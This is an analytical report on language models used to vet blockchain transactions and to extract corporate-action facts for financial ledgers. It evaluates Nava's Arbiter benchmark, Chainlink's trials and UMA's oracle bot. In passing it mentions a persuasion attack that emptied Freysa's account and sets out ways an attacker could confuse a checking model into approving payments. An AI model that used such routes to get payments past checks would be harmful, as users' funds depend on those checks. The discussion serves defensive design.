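The order for 0.48 WETH would probably fail at the amount check, which the exchanges' graphs share with Compound's. On the first level, the software would find that the transaction is an exchange, as the user requested, that its format is valid and that no address is on a sanctions list. The model would find nothing manipulative in the request. The loose limit might already fail the rule for risky settings. If it passed, the order would fail the amount check because 0.48 is below 0.50. Arbiter would reject the order with a reason such as "minimum received is below the user's limit", and the model would never compare the transaction with the request as a whole.

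But the amount check allows a tolerance, and Yao and colleagues don't give its size. The shortfall is 4 per cent, so a 5 per cent tolerance would let it through. The slippage check should then catch it, since 4 per cent is eight times what the user allowed, but neither that check nor the one that compares contract addresses is critical. The paper doesn't explain how Arbiter weighs a non-critical failure against other checks that pass. According to Nava's documentation, the product's records contain a weighted score and a verdict of pass, reject or review. Depending on the weights, a few favourable results from the model's checks might outweigh a failed rule.

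### What models and rules get wrong

Yao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for Arbiter's model checks and also tested it alone. When asked once about each Compound transaction, GPT-4o alone caught 52 per cent of technical faults, such as misplaced decimals and expired deadlines, and a third of legal faults, such as payments to sanctioned addresses. On Uniswap, it caught 30 per cent of technical faults.

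In one Compound case, a user wanted to repay a loan, but the transaction went to an address ending in 751f instead of 7563. The parts of the two addresses that Yao and colleagues print are otherwise identical. Software that compares the addresses character by character finds the difference at once, while a model can easily overlook it. A model also can't check an address against a sanctions list unless somebody gives it the list.

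GPT-4o was less accurate on Compound and CoW when the task was split into five steps. Yao and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes carrying over into later steps. In *TxSum*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain 187 complex Ethereum transactions. Experts judged that it described the outcome correctly 71 per cent of the time, but that only 53 per cent of its accounts of individual token movements were factually faithful.

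Fixed rules and language models make different kinds of errors. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI telephone agents, compared code with a language model on 744 checks of what happened in calls. Where reviewers settled a disagreement between the two, they found the model right seven times and the code right eight times. The code's errors all came from parsing speech, whereas the model missed evidence or gave inconsistent verdicts. This supports dividing the work as Arbiter does, with code handling numbers and a model reading language.

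### Building 18,000 cases

To test Arbiter, Yao and colleagues built a public benchmark called INTENT-TX-18K. They took 6,000 real transactions from June 2025, 2,000 from each service, and rebuilt each as a proposed transaction. A language model then wrote a matching request for each, copying every number and token name exactly. Another model rewrote some of these requests in different styles, such as that of a cautious beginner or a professional trader.

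The researchers made bad cases by changing one thing at a time, such as swapping the token, reducing the amount, letting the deadline expire or inserting a sanctioned address. This gave about 24,000 candidates. A language model checked that each bad case had one main fault, and people removed ambiguous cases and near-duplicates. The final set has 4,500 transactions to accept and 13,500 to reject.

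| Method | Accuracy, Compound | Accuracy, CoW | Accuracy, Uniswap | Right kind of fault named | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 97.4% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 68–75% | 5.2–6.9 |
| Fixed rules alone | 44.1% | 83.2% | 66.1% | 15–61% | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 64.3% | 61.5% | 69.2% | 37–42% | 2.2–6.9 |
| GPT-4o, majority of five answers | 69.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 43–47% | 7.1–14.5 |
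| GPT-4o, five steps | 61.7% | 60.1% | 72.5% | 3–47% | 6.7–15.0 |
| Rejecting everything | about 75% | about 75% | about 75% | none | 0 |

Arbiter wrongly accepted 3.0 per cent of the bad transactions on Compound, 2.0 per cent on CoW and 0.1 per cent on Uniswap. It was less accurate at explaining its refusals, and named the exact check given in the benchmark's labels for about half the bad transactions on Compound and Uniswap and 27 per cent on CoW. Some of these mismatches are harmless. For instance, the benchmark labels a wrong loan address as an attack, while Arbiter reported it as a technical fault.

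### Reasons to discount the comparison

The bottom row of the table shows that GPT-4o alone was a weak baseline. A program that rejected every transaction would beat it in all nine model-only tests. Yao and colleagues don't report testing GPT-4o with a calculator, and a current model with such tools would probably do much better on its own.

The F1 scores show a similar pattern. F1 combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of bad transactions caught, and Arbiter scored 98.2, 97.5 and 99.5. Yao and colleagues describe F1 as an average over acceptances and refusals, but their figures for Compound and CoW match the score for refusals alone. By that measure, rejecting every transaction would score about 86, and the model-only methods scored between 65 and 79. The model-only methods' Uniswap scores, 56 to 58, instead match the score for acceptances, and would be about 76 to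 80 if calculated for refusals.

The published percentages also show how many cases some of the tests used. For CoW, the results for four of the five methods exactly match a test of 2,000 cases, 488 of them valid. The majority vote's results match a test of only 47 cases, so its accuracy of 61.7 per cent could be off by about 14 points.

The rules-only program was a weak baseline too. In Yao and colleagues' description, it checked things such as format, slippage and expired deadlines, but apparently not whether the tokens and amounts matched the request. Arbiter's own rules do check that, but the paper doesn't include the obvious experiment of running those rules with the model switched off.

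When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a small Llama model of 8 billion parameters, Arbiter still caught 88 per cent of departures from the request and 94 per cent of technical faults on Compound. Its score fell to 49 per cent on the adversarial cases, which imitate an attacker's methods. The fixed rules therefore seem to account for most of what Arbiter catches outside the adversarial cases.

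The adversarial cases are also the most doubtful. In one, the user asks to withdraw a sum of USDC through a private channel "to maximize profit and skip slippage checks". The transaction appears to withdraw exactly that sum, but the benchmark requires a refusal because the request seeks to exploit other traders. Private channels also have an innocent use, which is to hide a pending trade from people who might exploit it. Another published case, a loan repayment, uses almost the same words, so a keyword search might have caught both. None of the listed violations contains text addressed to the checking model, the kind of attack that emptied Freysa's account ("Freysa: a language model guarding funds against persuasion").

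Real requests would be harder to match to transactions than the benchmark's. One benchmark request is to deposit 9.000026 USDC with fees under 0.000325 ETH, because the model that wrote it had to copy the transaction's figures. A person would probably ask to deposit 9 USDC and might not mention fees. *Intent2Tx* (2026), a benchmark for building transactions from requests, also uses a model to write requests from past transactions, though the model is instructed to use natural, casual wording.

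The style of a request alone affected Arbiter's accuracy. Yao and colleagues rewrote 500 valid Compound requests in four styles without changing the tokens or numbers. Accuracy was 97 per cent for short commands but 91 per cent for bulleted lists. Since the original requests were all valid, most of these errors were presumably wrong refusals. In the main test, Arbiter refused only 0.4 per cent of valid Compound transactions.

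On CoW, Arbiter refused 46 of the 488 valid orders, or 9.4 per cent. That matters more in practice than the accuracy score suggests, because three-quarters of the benchmark's cases are bad, while most real transactions are presumably good. If one order in 100 were bad, then out of 10,000 orders Arbiter would stop 98 of the 100 bad ones, but it would also refuse about 930 good ones. About nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and users might well start ignoring them.

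Nava also benefits commercially from good results. In *Nava raises $8.3 million in seed funding*, Kubinec (2026) reports that the company is building an escrow service that holds a user's money until an AI agent's transaction passes verification. One of the authors, Vyas Krishnan, is Nava's chief executive. Another, Ding Zhao, is its research lead and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Archetype's *Announcing Our Investment in Nava*. Because the benchmark is public, an outside team could repeat the test.

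### A model that can refuse but not authorise

Arbiter's design principle is more convincing than the evidence for its scores. A transaction should go through only if it passes every fixed rule and the model doesn't reject it. The model can then block additional transactions but can't override the rules. If the rules cap payments at 500 coins a day and permit only listed recipients, someone who gets every transaction past the model can still move at most 500 coins a day, and only to listed recipients.

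Adding a model to a set of rules therefore can't increase the number of bad transactions accepted, though it may increase the number of good ones refused. Arbiter's results on CoW don't quite fit this, because it missed three of 48 legal violations while the rules-only program missed one. The two had different rules, and the rules-only program refused nearly half of all valid orders, so it may have refused some of the illegal ones by accident. Still, the result is a reason to check that the model can't override Arbiter's fixed rules.

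Other designers recommend the same separation. In *When LLMs Sign Transactions*, the security firm Zealynx advises keeping lists of approved contracts, spending ceilings and limits on permissions outside the model. It also warns that a model can confidently explain a harmful transaction, so a good explanation can't replace these limits. Algithami ranks blockchain agents partly by such controls, from an agent that holds the private key with no limits to one whose transactions an outside program must vet and simulate before anyone signs them.

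Zealynx offers no tests, but *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports results from a trading system. In an internal evaluation, better models raised the share of correctly built exchanges from 87 to 96 per cent, and checks on the output and on execution raised it to 99.9 per cent. The paper also reports that 99.9 per cent of transactions settled in live trading, excluding proposals the system's rules had already refused.

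A model can regain the power to authorise in less obvious ways, such as by extracting the figures from the request. If it misreads a limit of 0.05 as 0.50, the amount check will approve a transaction of 0.48. The paper doesn't specify whether Arbiter uses a model for extraction. A safer system would show the user the extracted figures and ask them to sign those, so that the limit no longer depends on how a model read the request.

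The choice of rules creates a similar opening. Experts currently design each graph by hand, which Yao and colleagues say takes weeks. According to its documentation, Nava plans to have a small language model compose graphs for new services while the system is running. If the model left out the amount check, it would in effect approve any amount. Nava could prevent this by including critical checks in every graph that the model can't remove.

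A designer also has to decide what happens when the model gives no usable answer. In an experiment on AI agents that pass work to one another, *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats an unreadable verdict from its model as no objection. That may suit a monitor that only raises alarms. A system that approves payments should treat it as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker could get a payment through just by confusing the model.

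*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) goes further and removes the model from the final decision. An AI system first translates a written policy into Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. When an agent proposes a trade, a proof checker must verify that the trade satisfies the policy before it can go ahead. An agent can't persuade the checker to approve a trade that violates the translated policy, but if the translation is wrong, the checker will enforce the wrong policy.

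Fixed rules also restore much of what ordinary consensus loses when validators use language models. Nava lets users choose which verification services must check a transaction and how many have to approve it. Fourteen of Compound's 19 checks are rules that any service with the same data can recompute, so a service could fairly be slashed for reporting a false result on one of them. Only the other five raise the problems of honest disagreement and shared mistakes ("Semantic Quorum Assurance: choosing validators that fail differently"). Nava has a working test network but no main network yet.

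### Other tools for screening transactions

People also approve transactions they don't understand. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by altering what its staff saw on screen. The staff approved a transaction that looked routine but gave the attackers control of the funds. Several research groups have since used language models to screen transactions before anyone signs them.

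*DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) simulates a transaction and gathers information about its effects, the website that requested it and any blacklisted addresses. Several language models then label the transaction safe, suspicious or malicious. If their labels differ, each model is given the others' answers and produces a new one, for up to three rounds by default. If the labels still differ, the system takes a vote weighted by the models' confidence.

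DeepTx caught 89 per cent of phishing transactions, but the test included only 12 of them, each run three times. Without the website and blacklist data, it caught 22 per cent. Most of its success therefore came from that data, and a plain blacklist might have achieved some of the same success. The system raised no false alarms, but the test included only two legitimate transactions, too few to show much. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the discussion between models improved the results.

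Peng and colleagues leave the decision to a person. Their system, MATEX, explains a transaction in plain language and checks its draft against the raw record. They showed five malicious and five ordinary transactions to 20 people, half of whom also saw MATEX's explanations. Participants who saw the explanations refused 88 per cent of the malicious transactions, compared with 36 per cent for those who didn't. They also refused slightly fewer of the ordinary transactions, 8 per cent compared with 12.

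This test is more realistic than INTENT-TX-18K because its malicious transactions came from real attacks, but it is far smaller and the participants weren't signing under real pressure. Even with the explanations, they were willing to sign 6 of the 50 malicious transactions they saw. If any of those 6 gave a stranger unlimited permission to spend the user's tokens, a fixed cap on permissions would have blocked it whether or not the user understood the explanation.

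## Chainlink's corporate-actions trials: language models supplying facts to financial ledgers

In trials that the oracle company Chainlink ran with financial institutions in 2024 and 2025, language models read company announcements and extracted the facts from which other systems would later calculate payments. Unlike Arbiter's model, which judges transactions written by someone else, these models did not vote on payments. But if a model misreads an announcement, any payment calculated from that misreading will be wrong, however carefully validators check the arithmetic.

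### Why a misread announcement is expensive

A corporate action is an event that changes what a company's investors own or are owed, such as paying a dividend, merging with another company, or splitting each share into several cheaper ones. The company usually announces it in a press release or a PDF written for people. Data vendors, brokers and custodians (banks that hold securities for investors) each copy the details into their own systems, and their records don't always match.

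Chainlink's *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing*, the report on the 2025 trial, illustrates this with an invented company that splits its shares four for one. An investor with 1,000 shares at $100 should then have 4,000 at about $25. If a custodian's record omits the split, the account will show 1,000 shares at $25, an apparent loss of $75,000. If the record has the wrong date, the investor may sell shares that haven't arrived yet.

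Chainlink's report on the first trial, *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains*, cites industry research in which about 70 per cent of business units had each paid more than $2 million because of such errors, and some as much as $43 million. Bad data caused 56 per cent of the errors, and three-quarters of firms recheck the data by hand. Confirmed details can take 24 to 48 hours to reach the people managing the money.

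Chainlink's larger cost figures are harder to accept. The 2025 report gives a worldwide cost of $58 billion a year, estimated by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settles most American securities trades, and an average cost of $34 million per event, estimated by Citi. At that average, $58 billion would cover only about 1,700 events a year. The world has tens of thousands of listed companies, and many pay several dividends annually, so the two estimates must measure different things.

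### From a PDF to several ledgers

Eight institutions joined the first trial, including the Swiss bank UBS, the European settlement company Euroclear, and Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks. Software converted each announcement to text, and a language model identified the type of event. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then extracted details such as the amount and dates into a fixed set of fields.

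Each node in a Chainlink oracle network gave the document to all three models and compared their answers. If every answer matched, the node reported agreement. If the nodes also agreed with one another, the network signed the record and published it on three blockchains. Chainlink calls the result a "unified golden record", meaning one version that every institution can use.

Comparing answers across nodes protects against different faults than comparing answers across models. Suppose ten nodes each query the same three models, producing 30 answers. Comparing the nodes can expose an operator who alters a model's answer, but it does little to catch a model that misreads the announcement, because all ten nodes will probably receive the same misreading.

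The 2025 trial had 24 participants, including DTCC, and added two roles for people and institutions. A data contributor, such as a stock exchange or a company's agent, fills in details missing from the announcement. A data attestor, such as a transfer agent (the firm that keeps a company's list of shareholders), compares the record with its source and signs it. The signature changes the record's status from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed". Chainlink's software then sends the record to several blockchains. It also sends the record through Swift, in a standard message format, to banks' existing systems.

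| | 2024 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 8 | 24 |
| Events tested | 10 share announcements and 8 bond events | "Numerous", no count given |
| Languages | Not stated | Includes Spanish and Chinese |
| Agreement required | All outputs match | An adjustable supermajority, field by field |
| Agreement reached | All bond events, all but 7.2% of share events | 100% |
| Human confirmation | None | Attestors sign each record |
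| Models' accuracy against a checked record | Not reported | Not reported |

The 7.2 per cent appears to represent a single document. The ten share announcements contain about 13 events, and Chainlink names only one on which the models failed to agree, a Vodafone dividend. Its details were in a 51-page earnings report with tables and images, whereas most announcements run to a few pages. The system recorded on the ledger that the event needed manual review, as a designer would want.

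The perfect result for bonds is weaker evidence than eight events would suggest, because they come from only four documents, each used once for an interest payment and once for the bond's maturity. Even if all eight events were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 30 per cent.

The first trial also covered only mandatory events that applied to all investors and required no choice from them. Chainlink left mandatory events with a choice for later, along with voluntary events such as share buyback offers, where investors can lose money by missing the deadline to respond. The list of tested events does not include mergers either.

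### What 100 per cent agreement measures

Chainlink reports that in 2025 the models agreed on every event. CFOtech Australia, a trade publication, described the result as "nearly full consensus". It isn't clear that this improves on 2024, because the rules had changed. A supermajority can accept a record even when one model disagrees, and Chainlink doesn't give the threshold it used. The events may also have been easier. The 2025 report lists stock splits among the complex events left for the next phase, whereas four of the ten share announcements in 2024 involved splits.

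Agreement between the models is still some evidence that a record is correct. The sample record in the 2025 report has seven fields, so three models have to make 21 entries. If each entry were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all 21 would be right in only 81 per cent of records. Chainlink says that most mismatches in 2024 came from hallucinations (plausible but false output) by particular models. Comparing models is good at catching these, because two models that hallucinate a date are unlikely to produce the same one.

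Comparing the models' outputs can't catch a mistake that all the models make. Suppose the company with the four-for-one split had written only that investors "will receive three shares for each share held". The company means three additional shares, for a total of four. All three models take it to mean that three new shares replace each old one, and they record a three-for-one split. The company's name, the dates and the ratio match in every output, so the nodes sign the record. The investor's account then shows 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, worth $75,000 instead of $100,000.

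A higher rate of agreement can accompany lower accuracy. If three models read 100 announcements, agree on 93 and are right about 90 of those, the system publishes 93 records, 97 per cent of them correct, and sends the other seven to a person. If three more similar models made the same mistake on each of those seven, agreement would rise to 100 per cent, but only 90 per cent of the published records would be correct and nobody would review any of them. Models from different companies share many of their errors ("Semantic Quorum Assurance: choosing validators that fail differently"), so using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

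The difference between agreement and truth was already present in early designs for language-model oracles. Older oracles could combine prices by taking the median, which isn't possible with text. In *Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain*, Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the answer closest in meaning to the others, giving more weight to nodes that had previously agreed with the majority. For this method, they defined "truth" as the majority's untampered answer, "even if the response is not entirely accurate in content", so a bank shouldn't treat the result as confirmation of a dividend.

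The 2025 report claims "100% data accuracy" but credits this to the contributors and attestors, so the figure describes records after institutions had completed and approved them. If a record counts as accurate because an attestor signed it, every signed record is accurate by definition. The report doesn't give the number of records the attestors had to correct, which would be more useful.

Chainlink makes one accuracy claim about the models themselves, saying that they inferred missing ISINs, the 12-character codes that identify securities, and reached an accurate answer in every test case. It doesn't say how many cases there were or what it checked the codes against. If a code isn't in the document, it has to come from the model's training or another source. If a company has two classes of shares, three models might all supply the code of the better-known class. That code would be genuine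 and pass any format check, but it would identify the wrong security. A database lookup, or a contributor who knows which class is involved, seems a safer source.

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a separate test that measured GPT-4o's accuracy on heavily traded Polymarket bets. Chainlink could also measure accuracy on corporate actions by taking a few hundred old announcements, having specialists agree on the correct records, and counting the models' errors field by field. However, a model's training data may already cover old events, such as the 2022 Michelin share split included in the first trial.

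### UMA's bot, where anyone can object

Polymarket's usual oracle, UMA, has tested a language model in a more open setting, where anyone can challenge a proposed answer and holders of UMA's token may vote on the dispute.

UMA's first model for proposing answers was right about 60 per cent of the time, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). Its replacement, the Optimistic Truth Bot, began operating in March 2025. A program called the Router sends each question either to a search service, Perplexity, or to a tool that writes a short program to fetch a price or a sports score. The Overseer then checks the answer and, if the evidence is missing or the answer seems premature, sends the question back with a hint about what to fix.

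UMA reported that the bot was right about 95 per cent of the time, excluding early and ambiguous cases, and about 78 per cent of the time across all markets. If both figures cover the same set of markets, the excluded cases make up at least 18 per cent of them. The share would be 18 per cent if the bot got every excluded case wrong, and 38 per cent if it got half of them right. Both accuracy rates are below the 98.2 per cent for UMA's human proposers.

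The bot also had help from the people it was supposed to match. According to UMA (2025), the bot started work on a question only after a person had proposed an answer, which suggested that the evidence was available. The Overseer rejects an answer if Polymarket's prices imply at least 85 per cent confidence in the opposite one. This catches some bad data, such as a wrong score from a sports feed, but it also means that the bot's record partly reflects traders' judgement. The bot would probably do worse on questions where the traders were wrong. A trader with enough money could also try to delay a correct answer by pushing the price the other way.

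In July 2025 the bot was still only posting recommendations on X, so its wrong answers had not caused any payouts or disputed settlements. UMA planned to connect the bot to the oracle as it improved, but insisted that people should have the final say, under the slogan "AI proposes and humans decide".

A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, published in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that in nearly one in five Polymarket disputes over a year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts reach a vote. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is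 open to manipulation.

Many disputes are about what a question means, which a better search tool can't settle. One bettor put $567 on no ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders argued over whether it counted. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a much larger market held up by the word "permanent" in a question about a peace deal. Even if several models interpret "permanent" the same way, that doesn't establish what the bettors agreed to.

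### What a named signatory adds

An attestor offers a better remedy for the ambiguous share split. The company knows how many shares it intends to issue, and its transfer agent has to know too. An attestor can compare the models' record with its own instructions or telephone the company. Its signature is more valuable than another model's vote because it has information that the models lack.

Restricted membership also makes it harder for one person to pose as hundreds of validators, as an attacker could on GenLayer. Chainlink says that its oracle networks can be limited to operators with verified identities. In the 2025 trial, smart contracts determined who could add or confirm data and recorded each change. A bank that signed a false record could be identified from its signature, and could lose clients or be sued in addition to losing a deposit.

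UMA has moved partly in the same direction. In August 2025 it introduced a list of approved proposers but still let anyone challenge their proposals. By November the list had 177 addresses. UMA reported that wrong proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the kinds of question may explain part of the fall. UMA's managed oracle, which the security firm OpenZeppelin has audited, also lets administrators set bond sizes and restrict who may settle a request.

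On UMA, a wrong answer goes through if nobody challenges it, whereas with attestation even a correct record stays unconfirmed until somebody signs it, which is slower but safer for a payment. Attestation fails when attestors sign without checking properly. If 30 records in 1,000 are wrong and attestors catch nine-tenths of the errors, 3 wrong records remain. If attestors see that every model agrees and catch only half, 15 remain. Chainlink could measure how many errors attestors catch by giving them records with planted mistakes, but neither of its reports describes such a test.

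A shared record also removes checks that institutions now make separately. Three-quarters of firms verify the data by hand, so one may spot an error that another missed. If they all rely on a single confirmed record, they save that work, but an error reaches everyone at once. The record can be updated, and institutions that know one another can usually return a mistaken payment, but a contract that automatically issues shares on a blockchain would need its own correction procedure.

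Liability is the largest gap. Chainlink excluded it from the first trial, and in 2025 listed "liability assignment" among the matters for a third phase. The trials established who signs a record but not who pays when it is wrong. Who is liable will affect how carefully people check. An attestor facing a $43 million claim would probably read the whole announcement, as firms do today, which would remove much of the promised saving. Without that liability, the attestor might approve whatever the models produced.

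The 2024 report compares the design with industry standards, not regulatory rules, that the settlement companies DTCC, Euroclear and Clearstream wrote with the Boston Consulting Group. Chainlink says it addressed three of these controls, which cover links between blockchains, the vetting of networks and oracles, and compliance with transaction policies. None of the three limits how often a model may misread a document.

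Chainlink's staff wrote both trial reports, and the participants appear mainly in approving quotations. Ledger Insights' *DTCC, Swift, Euroclear in blockchain, AI Chainlink trials for corporate actions* was more measured. It said the system could cut costs significantly but noted that it isn't presented as a solution to every problem.

Chainlink has continued to work with Swift and UBS, two of the main participants in the trials. In September 2026, Chainlink (2026) announced that it was helping institutions connect to Swift's own blockchain ledger. In November, Chainlink (2026) announced a system built with UBS for structured notes, which are debts whose payout depends on other assets. Both projects are separate from the corporate-actions trials, and Chainlink does not appear to have published results from a third phase of those trials.
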